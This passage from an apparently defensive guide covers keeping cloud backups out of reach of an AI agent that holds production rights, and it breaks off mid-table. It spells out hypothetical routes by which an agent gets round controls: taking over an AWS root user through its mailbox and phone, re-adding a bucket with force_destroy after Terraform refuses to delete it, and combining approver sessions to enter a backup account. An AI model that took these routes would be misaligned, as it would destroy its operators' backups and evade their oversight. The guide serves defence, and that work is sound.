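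Sign-in to the vendor's console is a separate choice. The first user signs in to Veeam's console with a Veeam account and, according to Veeam, automatically becomes an OrganizationAdmin, who can manage users and change every setting. Other users can sign in with their Microsoft 365 accounts instead. Veeam's *Users and Roles* describes groups that give people access and roles when they sign in through Entra. This saves work, but as with any federated sign-in, an Entra administrator can then become a backup administrator.

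In *Security for Veeam Data Cloud*, a post on Veeam's forum, Flatz objected to signing in to his backup of Entra ID with the same Entra ID. His only alternative was a password without a second factor. Veeam's current instructions seem to require a second factor for Veeam accounts, which would remove the worst of the problem.

With separate sign-in, the console accepts only vendor-managed accounts, and no Entra group grants access to it. Password-reset messages and approvers' emailed codes are safe only in a mailbox outside the tenant, so Dana's Veeam account shouldn't use her work email address.

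### An agent with Global Administrator rights

Suppose a company backs up 400 mailboxes to an outside service that has its own storage and keeps copies for a year. The service does not allow early deletion or shorter retention. An agent has Global Administrator rights in the company's Microsoft tenant but no other credentials.

| Power | With shared sign-in | With separate sign-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
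| Delete a recovery point | No | No |
| Shorten retention | No | No |
| Stop or redirect new backups | Yes, by revoking consent or editing the backup policy | Yes, by revoking consent |
| Delete the vault | Only by persuading the vendor's support | Only by persuading the vendor's support |
| Destroy the encryption key | Only if the company keeps the key in its own Azure subscription | Only if the company keeps the key in its own Azure subscription |
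| Close the owning account | Yes, if administrators can cancel the service in the console | Only by stopping payment, if production pays the bill |
| Shut others out | Yes, from the console and from restores | From restores into the tenant, but not from the console |

If the service allowed deletion, the first two rows would change to "yes" for shared sign-in but stay at "no" for separate sign-in. Separate sign-in therefore helps a company most when the vendor lets the company's administrators delete copies.

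Suppose the agent revokes the service's consent on March 1, during an application review. With either kind of sign-in, the last good copy is from that day. If nobody notices the failed jobs and the company loses its mail on June 1, it can't restore the last 92 days of messages. The earlier copies still exist, and a Privileged Role Administrator can grant the consent again and start the restore. If the agent has also disabled that administrator's account, the company has to recover the tenant first.

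With separate sign-in, Dana can still open the console during that time and see which backups she has. She may be able to download the most urgent mail if the vendor offers downloads. With shared sign-in, she may be unable to check whether the copies exist, as happened to Crane after the PocketOS deletion.

### Google Workspace

A super administrator in Google Workspace can manage every user and setting. To connect a backup service, a super administrator typically sets up domain-wide delegation by entering the ID of the vendor's service account in Google's admin console, along with a list of scopes that define the data it may use. The service account can then act as any user in the company within those scopes, without asking the user. If a super administrator removes the entry, backups and restores stop.

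Google has separate scopes for reading and for changing many kinds of data. If the backup vendor supports it, a company can grant only the read scopes for nightly backups and add the write scopes when it needs to restore. An intruder who stole the service account's key could then read the company's mail but not delete it. However, a super administrator would have to be available to add the scopes after an incident.

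An agent with super administrator rights in Google Workspace has much the same powers as the agent in the table. It can remove the domain-wide delegation and, if the vendor's console accepts Google sign-ins, enter it as a backup administrator. It can also delete users. Google lets administrators restore a deleted account for 20 days. After that, the vendor's copy may be the only one, so a company should check that its vendor keeps copies for deleted users. Google can require a second super administrator to approve some sensitive changes. A company that uses this setting should check whether it covers domain-wide delegation and whether an agent could create the second administrator itself.

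Google Vault is a tool for keeping and searching data for legal purposes, not a backup system. Its retention rules can preserve messages that users have deleted, and staff can search and export them, but it isn't designed to restore thousands of mailboxes to an earlier date. An administrator with the right permissions can also change or delete the rules, and deleting a user's account generally removes the data Vault kept for that user.

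Microsoft describes legal holds as suited to export rather than mass restores. Retention policies in Purview, its compliance service, don't affect how long Microsoft 365 Backup keeps its copies, so an agent that edits those policies doesn't cause the backups to be deleted sooner.

### One vendor with access to many tenants

An outside backup service protects copies from production's administrators, but it also gives the vendor access to production. A vendor that backs up thousands of companies may store a credential for each company's tenant, much as a pull backup server can reach every machine it copies.

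In 2025, intruders targeted Commvault, a backup vendor whose Metallic service backs up Microsoft 365 and runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to a Commvault statement quoted by The Stack, Microsoft first flagged suspicious activity by a "nation state actor" in February. Commvault said the intruders may have accessed some credentials that certain customers used for their Microsoft 365 tenants.

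In *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault's SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA describes these credentials as client secrets, which work like passwords for applications. CISA writes that the intruders "may have accessed" the secrets, but also that this gave them unauthorized access to customers' tenants. CISA doesn't say how many customers were affected. It believes the activity may be part of a larger campaign against cloud software companies whose applications have default settings and broad permissions.

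Neither account mentions deleted data. But an intruder who controls a backup vendor's systems could reach a customer's production data through the stored secret and perhaps the backups through the vendor's storage. Production data and backups would then be at risk together, as in the PocketOS case. An AI agent that the vendor uses for customer support would pose a similar risk if it could read the stored secrets.

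CISA recommends several measures that limit what a stolen secret can do:

- Customers who control their own secrets should replace those that were in use between February and May 2025, and should then replace them at least every 30 days. The vendor needs each new secret too, because an agent that changes it only in Entra would stop the backups once the old one expires or somebody removes it.
- A Conditional Access policy can accept the backup application's sign-ins only from Commvault's own network addresses, so a stolen secret wouldn't work elsewhere. This is possible only for applications registered for a single tenant, and it requires an extra paid license from Microsoft.
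- Customers should check the tenant's applications for permissions they don't need. Whoever does this, whether a person or an agent, needs a list of the applications that run the backups, or the review could end in the revocation described above.
- Customers should watch Entra's audit logs for new credentials on the backup application. An intruder who has added a secret of their own can still sign in after the customer replaces the stolen one.

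## Who holds root and emergency credentials

Every cloud account and tenant has a way in for an owner who has lost all normal sign-ins. On AWS it is the root user, and in Entra it is usually a spare Global Administrator account. Companies keep these emergency, or "break-glass", credentials outside normal sign-in. An agent that can use or recover one can get in without Dana's account or Omar's approval, so a backup account is separate from production only to the extent that its recovery methods are.

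A root user can remove the account's other administrators and, unless a policy denies it, close the account, but it can't break a strict vault lock. It can also restore access if a company's only administrator accidentally removes their own permissions.

### The recovery chain of an AWS root user

The root user signs in with an email address, a password and a second factor. Replacing a lost password or second factor depends on access to the account's mailbox and phone.

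Suppose somebody has neither the password nor the second factor, but can read the root user's mail and answer its phone. AWS's *Recover an MFA protected identity in IAM* describes most of the steps they would take:

1. They enter the root address, choose "Forgot your password?" and set a new password through the link that AWS emails.
2. They sign in with the new password. When AWS asks for the second factor, they choose to troubleshoot it and sign in another way.
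3. They confirm a second email from AWS.
4. AWS calls the account's contact number, and they type six digits from the website on the phone's keypad.

Anyone who controls both the root user's email address and phone number can bypass the second factor, according to AWS's *Updating the root user email address for a member account*, and sign in as root. A customer can ask AWS Support to switch off the email-and-phone method, but then needs several second factors in case one breaks, and AWS allows up to eight.

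AWS's guidance conflicts on whether this recovery method still works once a root user has more than one second factor. *SEC01-BP02 Secure account root user and properties* warns that registering more than one switches the method off automatically. AWS's user guide recommends registering several and still describes the method for owners who have lost them all. A company should assume that a thief could use the method, but it shouldn't rely on the method to recover from a lockout.

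| Link in the chain | Who can take it over |
| --- | --- |
| Mailbox | Administrators of the mail service |
| Domain in the email address | Anyone who can change its registration or its DNS records, which direct mail to a server |
| Phone number | The phone company, administrators of an office phone system, and administrators of the AWS account, who can replace the number |
| Support desk | Anyone whose documents convince the staff |

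The domain of the root user's email address is easy to forget. AWS's *Troubleshoot issues with the root user* advises owners who have lost the mailbox to recreate the address or set up a catch-all that collects mail for addresses that no longer exist. If the company forgets to renew the domain, a stranger who buys it can do the same.

The root user's phone number protects encryption keys as well as the sign-in. If nobody can manage a key any longer, AWS Support can restore control of it after confirming the request through that number. An ordinary administrator of the account can change the number, so an agent that briefly holds an administrator role could substitute one it can answer. If it can also read the root mailbox, it could use that number after the role ends.

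AWS support is the last resort, and AWS's pages differ on what it can do. According to one, support staff cannot change credentials, while the recovery page tells customers to ask support to deactivate a second factor. According to *Changed phone but do not remember Root account MFA*, from the IT services firm SK C&C, the customer has to submit notarized documents and wait for AWS to review them. That should deter most thieves, but it is slow for an owner who needs a restore the same day.

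### A root mailbox in production's mail tenant

AWS recommends that the root user's email address be on the company's own domain, preferably as a distribution list, so that messages reach several people and the address still works when an employee leaves. Companies that follow this advice usually have the root mailbox in the same Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace tenant as the rest of their mail.

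Suppose the backup account's root user's email address is a mailing list with three members, and an agent has mail administrator rights because it fixes delivery problems. The agent could add a mailbox it reads to the list, or create a rule that copies incoming messages, then request a password reset and receive the link. These steps could look like ordinary support work. When an account's administrator has left, AWS suggests asking the company's email administrator to pass along the reset message, so an agent with a ticket that reads "We can't get into the old backup account" might follow that advice.

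A second factor stops this agent at the phone call. But if the office phones run through Microsoft Teams, an agent with Global Administrator rights can probably redirect the number too. Wharton Computing, which runs IT for a US business school, notes that the effective second factor for its root users is access to a shared phone number.

AWS tells customers to treat DNS, mail servers and phone providers as part of the security perimeter. For a backup account, that means a dedicated phone and a mailbox with a different mail provider, on a domain the company uses for nothing else. The company should register that domain outside both production and the backup account it helps to recover.

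### Removing root credentials from member accounts

A company can avoid keeping credentials for most of its root users. In November 2024, AWS (2024) launched central root access, which lets customers delete the root passwords, access keys and second factors of member accounts. According to AWS's *Centralize root access for member accounts*, accounts created within an organization now start without root credentials. Classmethod's *I tried recovering AWS account root user credentials* reports that AWS refuses password resets on such accounts and refers the person to their administrator, so control of the mailbox alone is not enough to regain root access.

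The power to bring the root user back then lies with the management account and with any account that it names as delegated administrator for IAM, AWS's permission service. AWS suggests a security account for this job. An agent with enough rights in the management account could carry out the root takeover mentioned earlier in four steps:

1. Change the root address to a mailbox it reads. AWS's *Update the root user email address* explains that the verification code goes to the new address, so the old owner doesn't have to agree.
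2. Delete any existing root credentials, which also deactivates the second factor.
3. Allow password recovery for the account.
4. Reset the password by email and sign in.

This sequence seems to avoid the phone call. AWS gives root users 35 days from their first sign-in attempt to register a second factor, and the agent could register its own.

Central root sessions give an agent little if it can already enter the backup account through the default administrator role, but a company that has deleted that role needs to block these sessions too. A service control policy that denies all root actions does this. An agent in the management account would have to remove the policy first, which would add one more event to the log. AWS's *Break glass access* describes another way in through emergency roles, which staff enter from the management account and which bypass service control policies. Such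 a role in the backup account would defeat the restrictions those policies place on the account.

Central root access does not extend to accounts in a different organization. An administrator can change the management account's root email address only by signing in to the web console as root. A company that uses central root access therefore has one root user to guard in each organization, or two in total if it keeps a separate organization for recovery.

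### Emergency accounts in Entra

Microsoft advises every tenant to have at least two emergency accounts with permanent Global Administrator rights. They provide access when an external identity provider fails or when nobody can receive a second-factor prompt. They also prevent a deadlock in Privileged Identity Management. If every administrator has to request their role, each request needs approval, and no approver is named, nobody can approve the first request.

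A long password in a sealed envelope is no longer enough to sign in to an emergency account, because Microsoft now requires a second factor for these accounts too. Microsoft recommends a passkey on a hardware key, or a certificate if the company already issues its own. The method should differ from the one administrators normally use. The accounts must exist only in the cloud, on the tenant's `onmicrosoft.com` domain, so that neither Active Directory nor a federated provider can affect them.

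Microsoft tells customers to exclude emergency accounts from any Conditional Access policy that could block them, and suggests a dedicated group for this. Anyone who can edit that group can exempt other accounts from the same policies, so it should be role-assignable.

Emergency accounts don't protect against an agent that is already a Global Administrator, because it can disable them or register its own key. Microsoft warns against including emergency account credentials in automated cleanup, since these accounts are unused by design.

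If the backup subscription is in the production tenant, production's emergency accounts can use elevated access to become Owner of that subscription, so the company has to guard them as backup credentials. A separate backup tenant needs its own pair of emergency accounts with their own keys.

### Theft against lockout

Stricter custody makes credentials harder to steal but easier to lose. *Suspended AWS account, root email broken because Route 53 domain stopped resolving*, a post on AWS's question forum, describes a customer being locked out with no attacker involved. AWS had suspended the account until the owner proved their identity, and would accept documents only through a link emailed to the root address. That address was on a domain registered through Route 53, AWS's own domain service. The domain stopped working after the suspension, so the email bounced. AWS would not change the root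 address of a suspended account, and when the customer used a public support form, they were only advised to sign in.

The customer had up to 90 days from the suspension to recover the account. The post includes only the customer's side and not the outcome. If the account had held a company's backups, they would have been intact but inaccessible, like Nine PBS's archive. Smaller errors can have the same effect. In *Lost MFA Access and Incorrect Phone Number on AWS Root Account*, a customer who changed phones and lost the authenticator app couldn't use the phone check either, because the registered number was missing a digit.

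A simple calculation shows how storage affects the risks of theft and loss. Suppose that each envelope, password or key has a 1% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost or broken each year, and that these events are independent. The rates are invented.

| What the company stores | Thief gets in | Company can't get in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Password and key in one envelope | 1% | 5% |
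| Two such envelopes in different places | 2% | 0.25% |
| One password and one key, stored apart | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Two passwords and two keys, all stored apart | 0.04% | 0.5% |

Splitting the password from the key makes theft a hundred times less likely but nearly doubles the risk of lockout. Keeping a second copy of each then cuts the lockout risk to a tenth of its level before the split, and theft stays rare. In practice, a single fire or a dispute with one employee can remove several items at once, and a thief who controls the mailbox and phone doesn't need the stored items.

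Whether to guard more against theft or loss of the root credentials should depend on the vault's settings. With a strict lock, the worst a thief with root access can do is close the account, which is deleted only after 90 days, so the company still has time to react. Extra copies of the credentials are then worth the slightly higher risk of theft. Without a lock, the thief can delete everything immediately. Multi-party approval provides another way into an air-gapped vault, which makes losing the root credentials less serious.

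### Dividing custody between two groups

AWS recommends that one group of administrators hold the root password and another the second factor, so that signing in takes one person from each. It also recommends that different groups control the root user's mailbox and phone number. A company can follow both recommendations and still let one group sign in alone. If the people who hold the hardware key can also read the root mailbox, they can reset the password by email and sign in with the key.

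Anyone with the password and a hardware key, the mailbox and a hardware key, or the mailbox and the phone can become root. Two groups can hold all the credentials without either being able to become root alone if one holds the password, the mailbox and the domain, and the other holds the hardware keys and the phone.

The company can separate an Entra emergency account's hardware key from its PIN in the same way. Microsoft advises keeping credentials in fireproof safes in separate locations and changing the combinations whenever someone with access leaves. AWS advises logging every retrieval.

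Staff should use root and emergency credentials only on a workstation where no agent runs. AWS's `aws login` command lets a person signed in as root pass temporary root credentials to the command line, and an agent running in that terminal could use them. Microsoft requires a designated secure workstation for emergency accounts.

Any use of root or emergency credentials should raise an alarm. AWS's threat detection service, GuardDuty, can report the use of root credentials, and a `PasswordRecoveryRequested` event in the activity log records a request for a password reset. Microsoft's sample alert rule fires on a single sign-in by an emergency account. Like alarms for account closures, these alarms need a channel outside the affected systems.

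Microsoft recommends a rehearsal at least every 90 days and after changes in IT staff. During the rehearsal, staff fetch the credentials, sign in, perform an administrative task and check that the alarm went off. For a root user, they should also send a message to the mailbox and call the phone.

### Why an agent must not be able to read them

After the PocketOS deletion, four common places for passwords look unsuitable for root and emergency credentials:

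- **Password managers.** Even one with its own sign-in is unsafe if an agent works in the browser that fills in its entries.
- **Secrets stores.** These services hand passwords to any program whose role may read them, and deployment roles often may. If the store is in the account that the password opens, the company also loses the password when it loses the account.
- **Code repositories.** They keep old versions, so deleting a file doesn't delete the password it contained.
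- **Ticket systems.** People paste passwords into tickets during emergencies, and a support agent reads old tickets to find out how someone solved a similar problem.

The setup code for an authenticator app needs the same care, because anyone who has it can generate the second factor. If a screenshot of the code is stored next to the password, anyone who finds them has both factors. A hardware key avoids this, since nobody can copy it from a file.

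### A sample custody record

Marlow Freight, a fictional company, keeps its backups in a separate AWS organization and a separate Entra tenant. The company's October 1, 2026 record covers the root user of the organization's management account and the tenant's two emergency accounts, and contains no secrets.

| Item | Holder | Place | Last test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root password and emergency key PINs, copy 1 | Finance director | Head office safe | September 8, 2026 |
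| Root password and emergency key PINs, copy 2 | Company lawyer | Bank deposit box | September 8, 2026 |
| Root mailbox | Finance director and lawyer | Outside mail provider, opened on a dedicated laptop | September 8, 2026 |
| Registration of the mailbox's domain | Company lawyer | Outside registrar, paid until 2031 | September 8, 2026 |
| Root key 1 and emergency key 1 | Omar, security | Second office safe | September 8, 2026 |
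| Root key 2 and emergency key 2 | Head of operations | Warehouse safe | September 8, 2026 |
| Contact phone | Omar, security | Second office safe | March 3, 2026 |

Neither Omar nor the finance director can sign in alone. A fire in any one building would still leave a password and a key elsewhere. Nobody has called the phone for 212 days, so a call is overdue. If its contract has lapsed, the company would have no way to regain access after both root keys failed, and the phone company may have given the number to somebody else.

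## Copies held with a second provider or offline

Marlow Freight's custody arrangements protect it from a thief, a fire or an agent with production rights. They don't help if AWS stops serving the company, because its production and backup organizations are both on AWS. A copy at a second provider or on a disconnected disk covers that case. It also protects against an agent, provided the agent's credentials don't give access to both production and the copy.

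### What every account at one provider shares

All accounts at a provider use its control plane. In Google Cloud, a system called Service Control checks authorization, policy and quotas for every API request, according to ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company. On June 12, 2025, a policy change with blank fields entered that system. The faulty data spread worldwide within seconds and made Service Control crash repeatedly, according to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025). GitLab, a code-hosting company that uses Google Cloud, quotes Google in its *Incident Review* as saying the fault was "impacting all services". During the outage, a company with a locked vault in a well-isolated project would still have had its vault, but it might not have been able to start a restore.

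AWS's Northern Virginia region was disrupted for fourteen and a half hours on October 19 and 20, 2025, based on the start and end times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Moyo (2025), in *AWS hit by global outage*, quotes AWS's warning that customers might also have trouble opening support cases. AWS's approval teams depend on that region, so a fault there could block both the emergency route to an air-gapped vault and access to AWS support on the same day.

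A provider can also suspend a customer. The June 2026 version of the AWS customer agreement lets AWS do so immediately upon notice for non-payment, possible fraud or a security risk to others. An agent could cause a suspension without touching a backup, for instance by scanning other companies' systems from a production account. Under the agreement, the customer is responsible for everything that happens under its accounts, authorized or not. AWS can also suspend access to all of its services, so the customer might lose access to a separate backup account too.

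Google Cloud suspended Railway by mistake on May 19, 2026, less than four weeks after the PocketOS deletion. Railway's *Incident Report* attributes the suspension to an automated action that affected many Google Cloud accounts, with no warning to individual customers. Railway got its account back at 22:29 UTC, within 20 minutes of the first alarm, but the disks, servers and network needed separate recovery, and the outage lasted about eight hours. Railway's customers couldn't reach their database backups during that time, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). Railway had just added a 48-hour delay to API deletions, but it didn't help these customers because the outage didn't involve a deletion.

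A provider's staff can make mistakes that customer permissions cannot prevent. UniSuper, an Australian retirement fund with more than 647,000 members, ran its systems on a private cloud, a group of servers that Google Cloud operates for one customer. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google operators left one field blank when they set up the private cloud in early 2023. Google's system filled in a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper got no notice because Google sent notices only for deletions that customers requested.

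UniSuper (2024) first said that the deletion had wiped its copies in two geographies, and that backups with an additional provider had minimized the data loss. UniSuper's page now refers readers to Google's later account, which says the deletion affected one of UniSuper's several private clouds, spread over two zones of one region. According to Google, backups in its storage service in that region survived and helped with the restoration, along with third-party backup software. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* claims that UniSuper would have lost everything without its outside copy. This is probably an overstatement if Google's account is right, though UniSuper could hardly have known in the first hours which copies had survived. Data Center Dynamics reports that online services were back by May 13, and Notebookcheck reports full restoration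 on May 15, after about two weeks.

Support staff can also be wrong about what still exists. In *AWS deleted my 10-year account and all data without warning*, Seuros (2025) describes losing his account on July 23, 2025, despite having redundant copies within AWS. Support told him that his data was gone. Tom's Hardware's *AWS user's data returned* reports that AWS restored the account on August 6, after one employee took up his case, and that AWS had only stopped his servers. For those two weeks, he was in the same position as Crane after the PocketOS deletion.

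The providers in these cases cut off access or deleted production environments, but no locked backup is known to have disappeared. These cases are much better evidence that customers can lose access to their backups than that the backups themselves can be lost.

### What a second provider removes

If UniSuper also keeps its data with another company, a Google operator who leaves a field blank can't delete that copy, and a crash in Google's Service Control can't block access to it. A suspension, billing dispute or wrong answer from support at Google can't affect it either. The second provider's control plane, billing department or staff can also fail, but UniSuper loses everything only if both providers fail at once.

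Failures of the two accounts have to be independent, but small shared dependencies can link them. If the company pays both providers with one card, an expired card can put both accounts in arrears in the same month. If both providers send their warnings to the production mail system, nobody can read them while that system is down.

A second provider doesn't protect against bad data, because a nightly copy includes whatever an agent corrupted that day. AWS advises keeping recovery points for longer than the company is likely to take to notice a problem, and this advice also applies to the second copy.

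### How the separation gets lost

Railway ran customers' programs at Google Cloud, at AWS and in its own data centers. The programs at AWS and in its own data centers kept running during the suspension, but Railway's network looked up their locations through a service hosted in Google Cloud. Once the cached locations expired, nobody could reach those programs. Railway is now removing that dependency. Backups at a second provider can become unreachable in the same way if finding them depends on a service at the first.

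#### One pipeline

Many companies describe their cloud resources in text files, a practice called infrastructure as code. When a change to those files is approved, a program called a deployment pipeline creates or deletes resources to match.

Suppose a company runs production on Google Cloud and sends nightly copies to a storage bucket on AWS. One repository describes both, and one pipeline applies changes through Terraform with an administrator credential for each cloud. Someone asks an agent that works on the repository, and has no cloud credentials of its own, to cut storage costs.

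1. The agent finds a database in Google Cloud that looks like a duplicate and an AWS bucket that no application reads. It removes both from the files.
2. The pipeline runs. Terraform deletes the database, which was the live one, because it deletes whatever disappears from the files. It refuses to delete the bucket, because the bucket isn't empty.
3. The error names a setting, `force_destroy`, that overrides the refusal. The agent puts the bucket back in the files with that setting turned on and runs the pipeline again.
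4. The agent removes the bucket a second time, and Terraform deletes it with all the backups inside.

A reviewer who has to approve each change might catch this, but the request would be described as "remove unused storage", and the reviewer may know only one of the two clouds. A compliance-mode lock on the files in the bucket would have stopped step 4.

The remedy is a second repository and pipeline that only the backup team can edit. Production's pipeline then needs only permission to add files in the second cloud, or no permission there if the second cloud pulls the copies.

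The repository that holds the template files also needs a backup. AWS's recovery design rebuilds servers and permissions from these files and assumes that the attack didn't reach them, but an agent that can edit the repository can change what a recovery would build. CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide* recommends keeping copies of the template files offline.

#### One sign-in and one secrets store

The second provider needs its own accounts. If staff sign in to both clouds through the same Entra tenant, its Global Administrators can get into the second cloud as easily as the first, and an Entra outage locks the company out of both.

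Any program allowed to read a secrets store that holds both clouds' keys can get both. Such a store can also make the second copy unusable without any theft. If a backup program encrypts data before sending it to the second cloud, and the key exists only in the AWS account, a suspension of that account would leave the company unable to decrypt the copy. NCSC suggests that backup services let customers put a master key on paper, as text or a QR code, and lock it in a safe. This seems close to essential for a copy meant to survive the loss of a provider.

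### A second cloud, a vendor's cloud and offline media

A company that keeps a backup copy in a second cloud controls that copy itself. It sets the retention period and the lock, and it has to monitor the bill and a set of permissions that its staff may not know well.

A backup vendor's own cloud takes over that work, and some vendors refuse to delete copies early. But a vendor's product doesn't necessarily store copies with a second provider. Veeam's backup program for AWS keeps its immutable copies in Amazon's storage service, so they are still at AWS, although neither the provider's tools nor technical support can remove them early. A copy with a vendor that runs in Microsoft's cloud, as Commvault's service does, would survive the suspension of the customer's accounts but not necessarily a fault across Azure. Microsoft could suspend the vendor, as Google suspended Railway. Nine PBS lost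 access to its archive because its vendor's contract ended, so the company should also ask how it would get its data if the vendor closed.

Offline media are tapes or disks that no computer can reach. In *Offline backups in an online world*, a 2019 post for NCSC, James L says at least one backup should be offline at any given time. He points out that the popular 3-2-1 rule (three copies, on two devices, one of them offsite) doesn't require this. A company could follow the rule with copies in production, on a network drive and in a cloud bucket, and an agent with write access to all three could erase them all. A tape inside an automated library isn't offline either, because the backup software can load and erase it.

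If staff use two backup disks and swap them every Monday, the copy on the shelved disk is up to seven days old. If an agent empties the production server and the connected disk on a Sunday, the company loses almost a week of work. Staff must also stop the agent before they connect the other disk, or it may empty that one too.

James L accepts cloud storage as offline if it refuses connections when not in use and the machines that write to it hold no valid credentials between jobs. Such storage can open for an hour every night, which shortens the gap between copies to a day. The company has to control the opening from the storage side, because an agent that can edit the connection rule can open the storage at any time.

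The cost and speed depend mostly on the amount of data. Suppose a company has 20 terabytes, of which 200 gigabytes change each day, and its cloud provider charges $0.09 per gigabyte transferred out, though real prices vary by provider and volume. Sending the first copy to another cloud costs $1,800, and sending each night's changes costs $18. The table assumes a connection that sustains 1 gigabit a second and LTO-9 tape, a common format that reads at up to 400 megabytes a second.

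| | Second cloud | Backup vendor's cloud | Tape or disconnected disk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can delete | Administrators of that account, unless a strict lock applies | The vendor, and the customer's administrators if the plan allows it | Anyone who can get to the shelf |
| How quickly | Minutes | Minutes, or after a grace period | As long as it takes to reach the media |
| Likely age of the newest copy | A day or less | A day or less | Days to weeks |
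| Time to restore 20 terabytes | About 44 hours | About 44 hours, or longer if the vendor limits speed | About 14 hours to read with one tape drive, after fetching the tapes |
| Transfer charge for that restore | $1,800 | Set by the contract | None to read the media |

The tape loses its advantage if the company restores into a cloud, because the data must travel over the same connection, which again takes 44 hours. A faster connection helps more than a faster drive. At 10 gigabits a second, restoring from the second cloud takes less than five hours.

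### Whether a lock at one provider is enough

AWS's May 2026 recovery design relies on a logically air-gapped vault and includes no second provider. There are good reasons not to add one. An agent or intruder comes in through the customer's credentials, and a compliance lock stops any of those credentials from deleting the backups. Multi-party approval allows recovery if the owning account is lost. A company can also meet all of NCSC's 2024 principles for cloud backups with one provider. Each additional provider adds credentials to guard, and a company that sets up its second copy in a hurry may protect it less well than the first.

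CISA recommends offline, encrypted backups, because ransomware often looks for any backup it can reach, and advises organizations to consider several clouds "in case all accounts under the same vendor are impacted". It also urges caution with immutable storage because such storage doesn't satisfy certain regulations and a wrong setting can be expensive, but it doesn't claim that locks fail.

AWS's contract is the stronger argument for a second provider. AWS can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, and immediately for some causes. After an ordinary termination it leaves the customer's data in place for another 30 days, but that promise doesn't cover termination for cause. The 90-day period for locked vaults applies when the customer closes the account. A ten-year lock therefore prevents early deletion by AWS's software and support staff, but it doesn't oblige AWS to keep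 the customer for ten years. The agreement also makes customers responsible for backing up their content and excludes AWS's liability for its value.

The disagreement is mostly about which loss a company is planning for. Against an agent with production rights, a second provider adds little to a strict lock in a separate account. But a lock doesn't give the company access to its data after a suspension or an operator's mistake. A company that could survive two weeks without its backups, roughly the length of the UniSuper and Seuros cases, can reasonably rely on one provider. A company that couldn't needs to copy only some of its data elsewhere. For a business like PocketOS, a nightly export of reservations and customer records might come to 5 gigabytes, which would cost 45 cents to send at the price assumed above. With that export, the rental firms could have looked up that Saturday's bookings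 while Railway searched for the rest of the data.

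## Tracing the paths from an agent's credentials to backup deletion

A second provider protects a company's backups only if no credential in production leads to it. A deployment pipeline, a mailbox and a directory role can each look harmless in a permissions review but together form a privilege path, a chain of permitted steps from one credential to a power that nobody gave it directly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the agent has permission for every step in such a chain, so a system that checks each request separately can't detect their combined effect. A company can look for these chains by drawing its credentials and systems as a graph and working outward from the credentials its agent holds.

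### The method

The nodes of the graph are identities, credentials, machines and accounts. An edge runs from X to Y if whoever controls X can act as Y, change Y, or read Y's secret. The right to change a program counts because whoever holds it can make the program do anything its role allows.

1. List the sources, which are all the credentials the agent holds or can read.
2. List the targets, which are the seven powers over backups, and note which nodes have them.
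3. Mark the sources as reachable.
4. Follow every edge that starts at a reachable node, and mark the node at its other end.
5. Mark a k-of-n approval only when at least k of its approvers were already reachable.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until a round adds nothing.
7. Find the smallest set of edges whose removal cuts every path to the targets, and run the expansion again without them.

The expansion always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one node. Nodes never leave the reachable set, since an agent that gains a new credential keeps the old ones. Hu and Khurshid (2023) use the same kind of expansion in *TAC*, an AWS detector they have since revised. It took less than 40 seconds on a real company's configuration with 251 users, roles and other entities.

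Approvals work like a k-of-N gate, which engineers have long used to analyze equipment failures. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) defines it as a gate whose output occurs only if at least k of its N inputs do. An agent therefore satisfies a two-of-three approval requirement if it reaches any two of the three approvers.

Standard algorithms quickly find the smallest cut in a graph without approvals, even a large one. Approvals make the problem NP-complete, according to *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019* (2019), so no known method stays fast for every large graph. *Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) uses a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies a list of logical conditions at the lowest total penalty. A company with a ten-node graph can try every pair of edges instead.

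The hard part of tracing these paths is usually deciding which edges exist. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), which introduces a program that maps AWS permissions, gives the example of a deployment role whose policy lets it create a function and run it as an administrator. The role can't actually do this, because its permissions boundary, a ceiling on what its policies can grant, omits one of the permissions it would need. Someone who read only the policy would wrongly draw an edge from the role to full control.

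### A worked company

Tolland Print, a fictional company, has its production, backup and management accounts in one AWS organization. An AI agent runs on the laptop of Ines, a production administrator and one of three people who approve access to the backup account. The backup vault has a governance lock and a customer-managed key, so an administrator of the backup account can remove the lock, delete the copies and schedule the key for deletion.

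The graph has ten nodes and 14 edges.

| From | To | Why the edge exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production administrator role | Deployment pipeline | Can change it, because its server runs in the production account |
| Production administrator role | Identity provider | Can change the server that copies users to Entra ID, including a Global Administrator without a second factor |
| Deployment pipeline | Management account | Can act as an administrator there, to apply organization policies |
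| Identity provider | Management account | Can act as the staff who sign in through Entra |
| Identity provider | Root mailbox | Can change who reads it, because it is in the same Microsoft tenant |
| Identity provider | Ines, Tom and Wei, the approvers (three edges) | Can act as them by resetting their sign-in |
| Ines, Tom and Wei | Approval service (three edges) | One vote each |
| Approval service | Backup account | Grants an administrator role for an hour after two votes |
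| Management account | Backup account | Can act as an administrator through the default role |
| Root mailbox | Backup account | Can read the root password reset link, and nobody has registered a second factor |

Synchronizing a Global Administrator account was the mistake that let Storm-0501 into its victim's cloud. The agent's paths start from the production administrator role and Ines's approver session, which is open in her browser.

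| Round | Newly reachable |
| --- | --- |
| Start | Production administrator role, Ines |
| 1 | Deployment pipeline, identity provider |
| 2 | Management account, root mailbox, Tom, Wei |
| 3 | Approval service, backup account |
| 4 | Nothing |

After three rounds the agent can reach everything and has all seven powers. Administrator rights in the backup account give it five of them. Closing that account requires either the management account or the root sign-in. The production role alone is enough to stop new backups.

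#### Removing edges

The agent has four routes into the backup account:

- production role, pipeline, management account
- production role, identity provider, management account
- production role, identity provider, root mailbox
- production role, identity provider, Tom or Wei, whose vote joins the one from Ines's session

The pipeline route and the mailbox route share no edges, so the smallest cut must remove at least two edges to block both.

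Suppose Tolland's staff work through the problems as they notice them, starting with the management account.

| Edge removed, in order | Routes left | Powers left |
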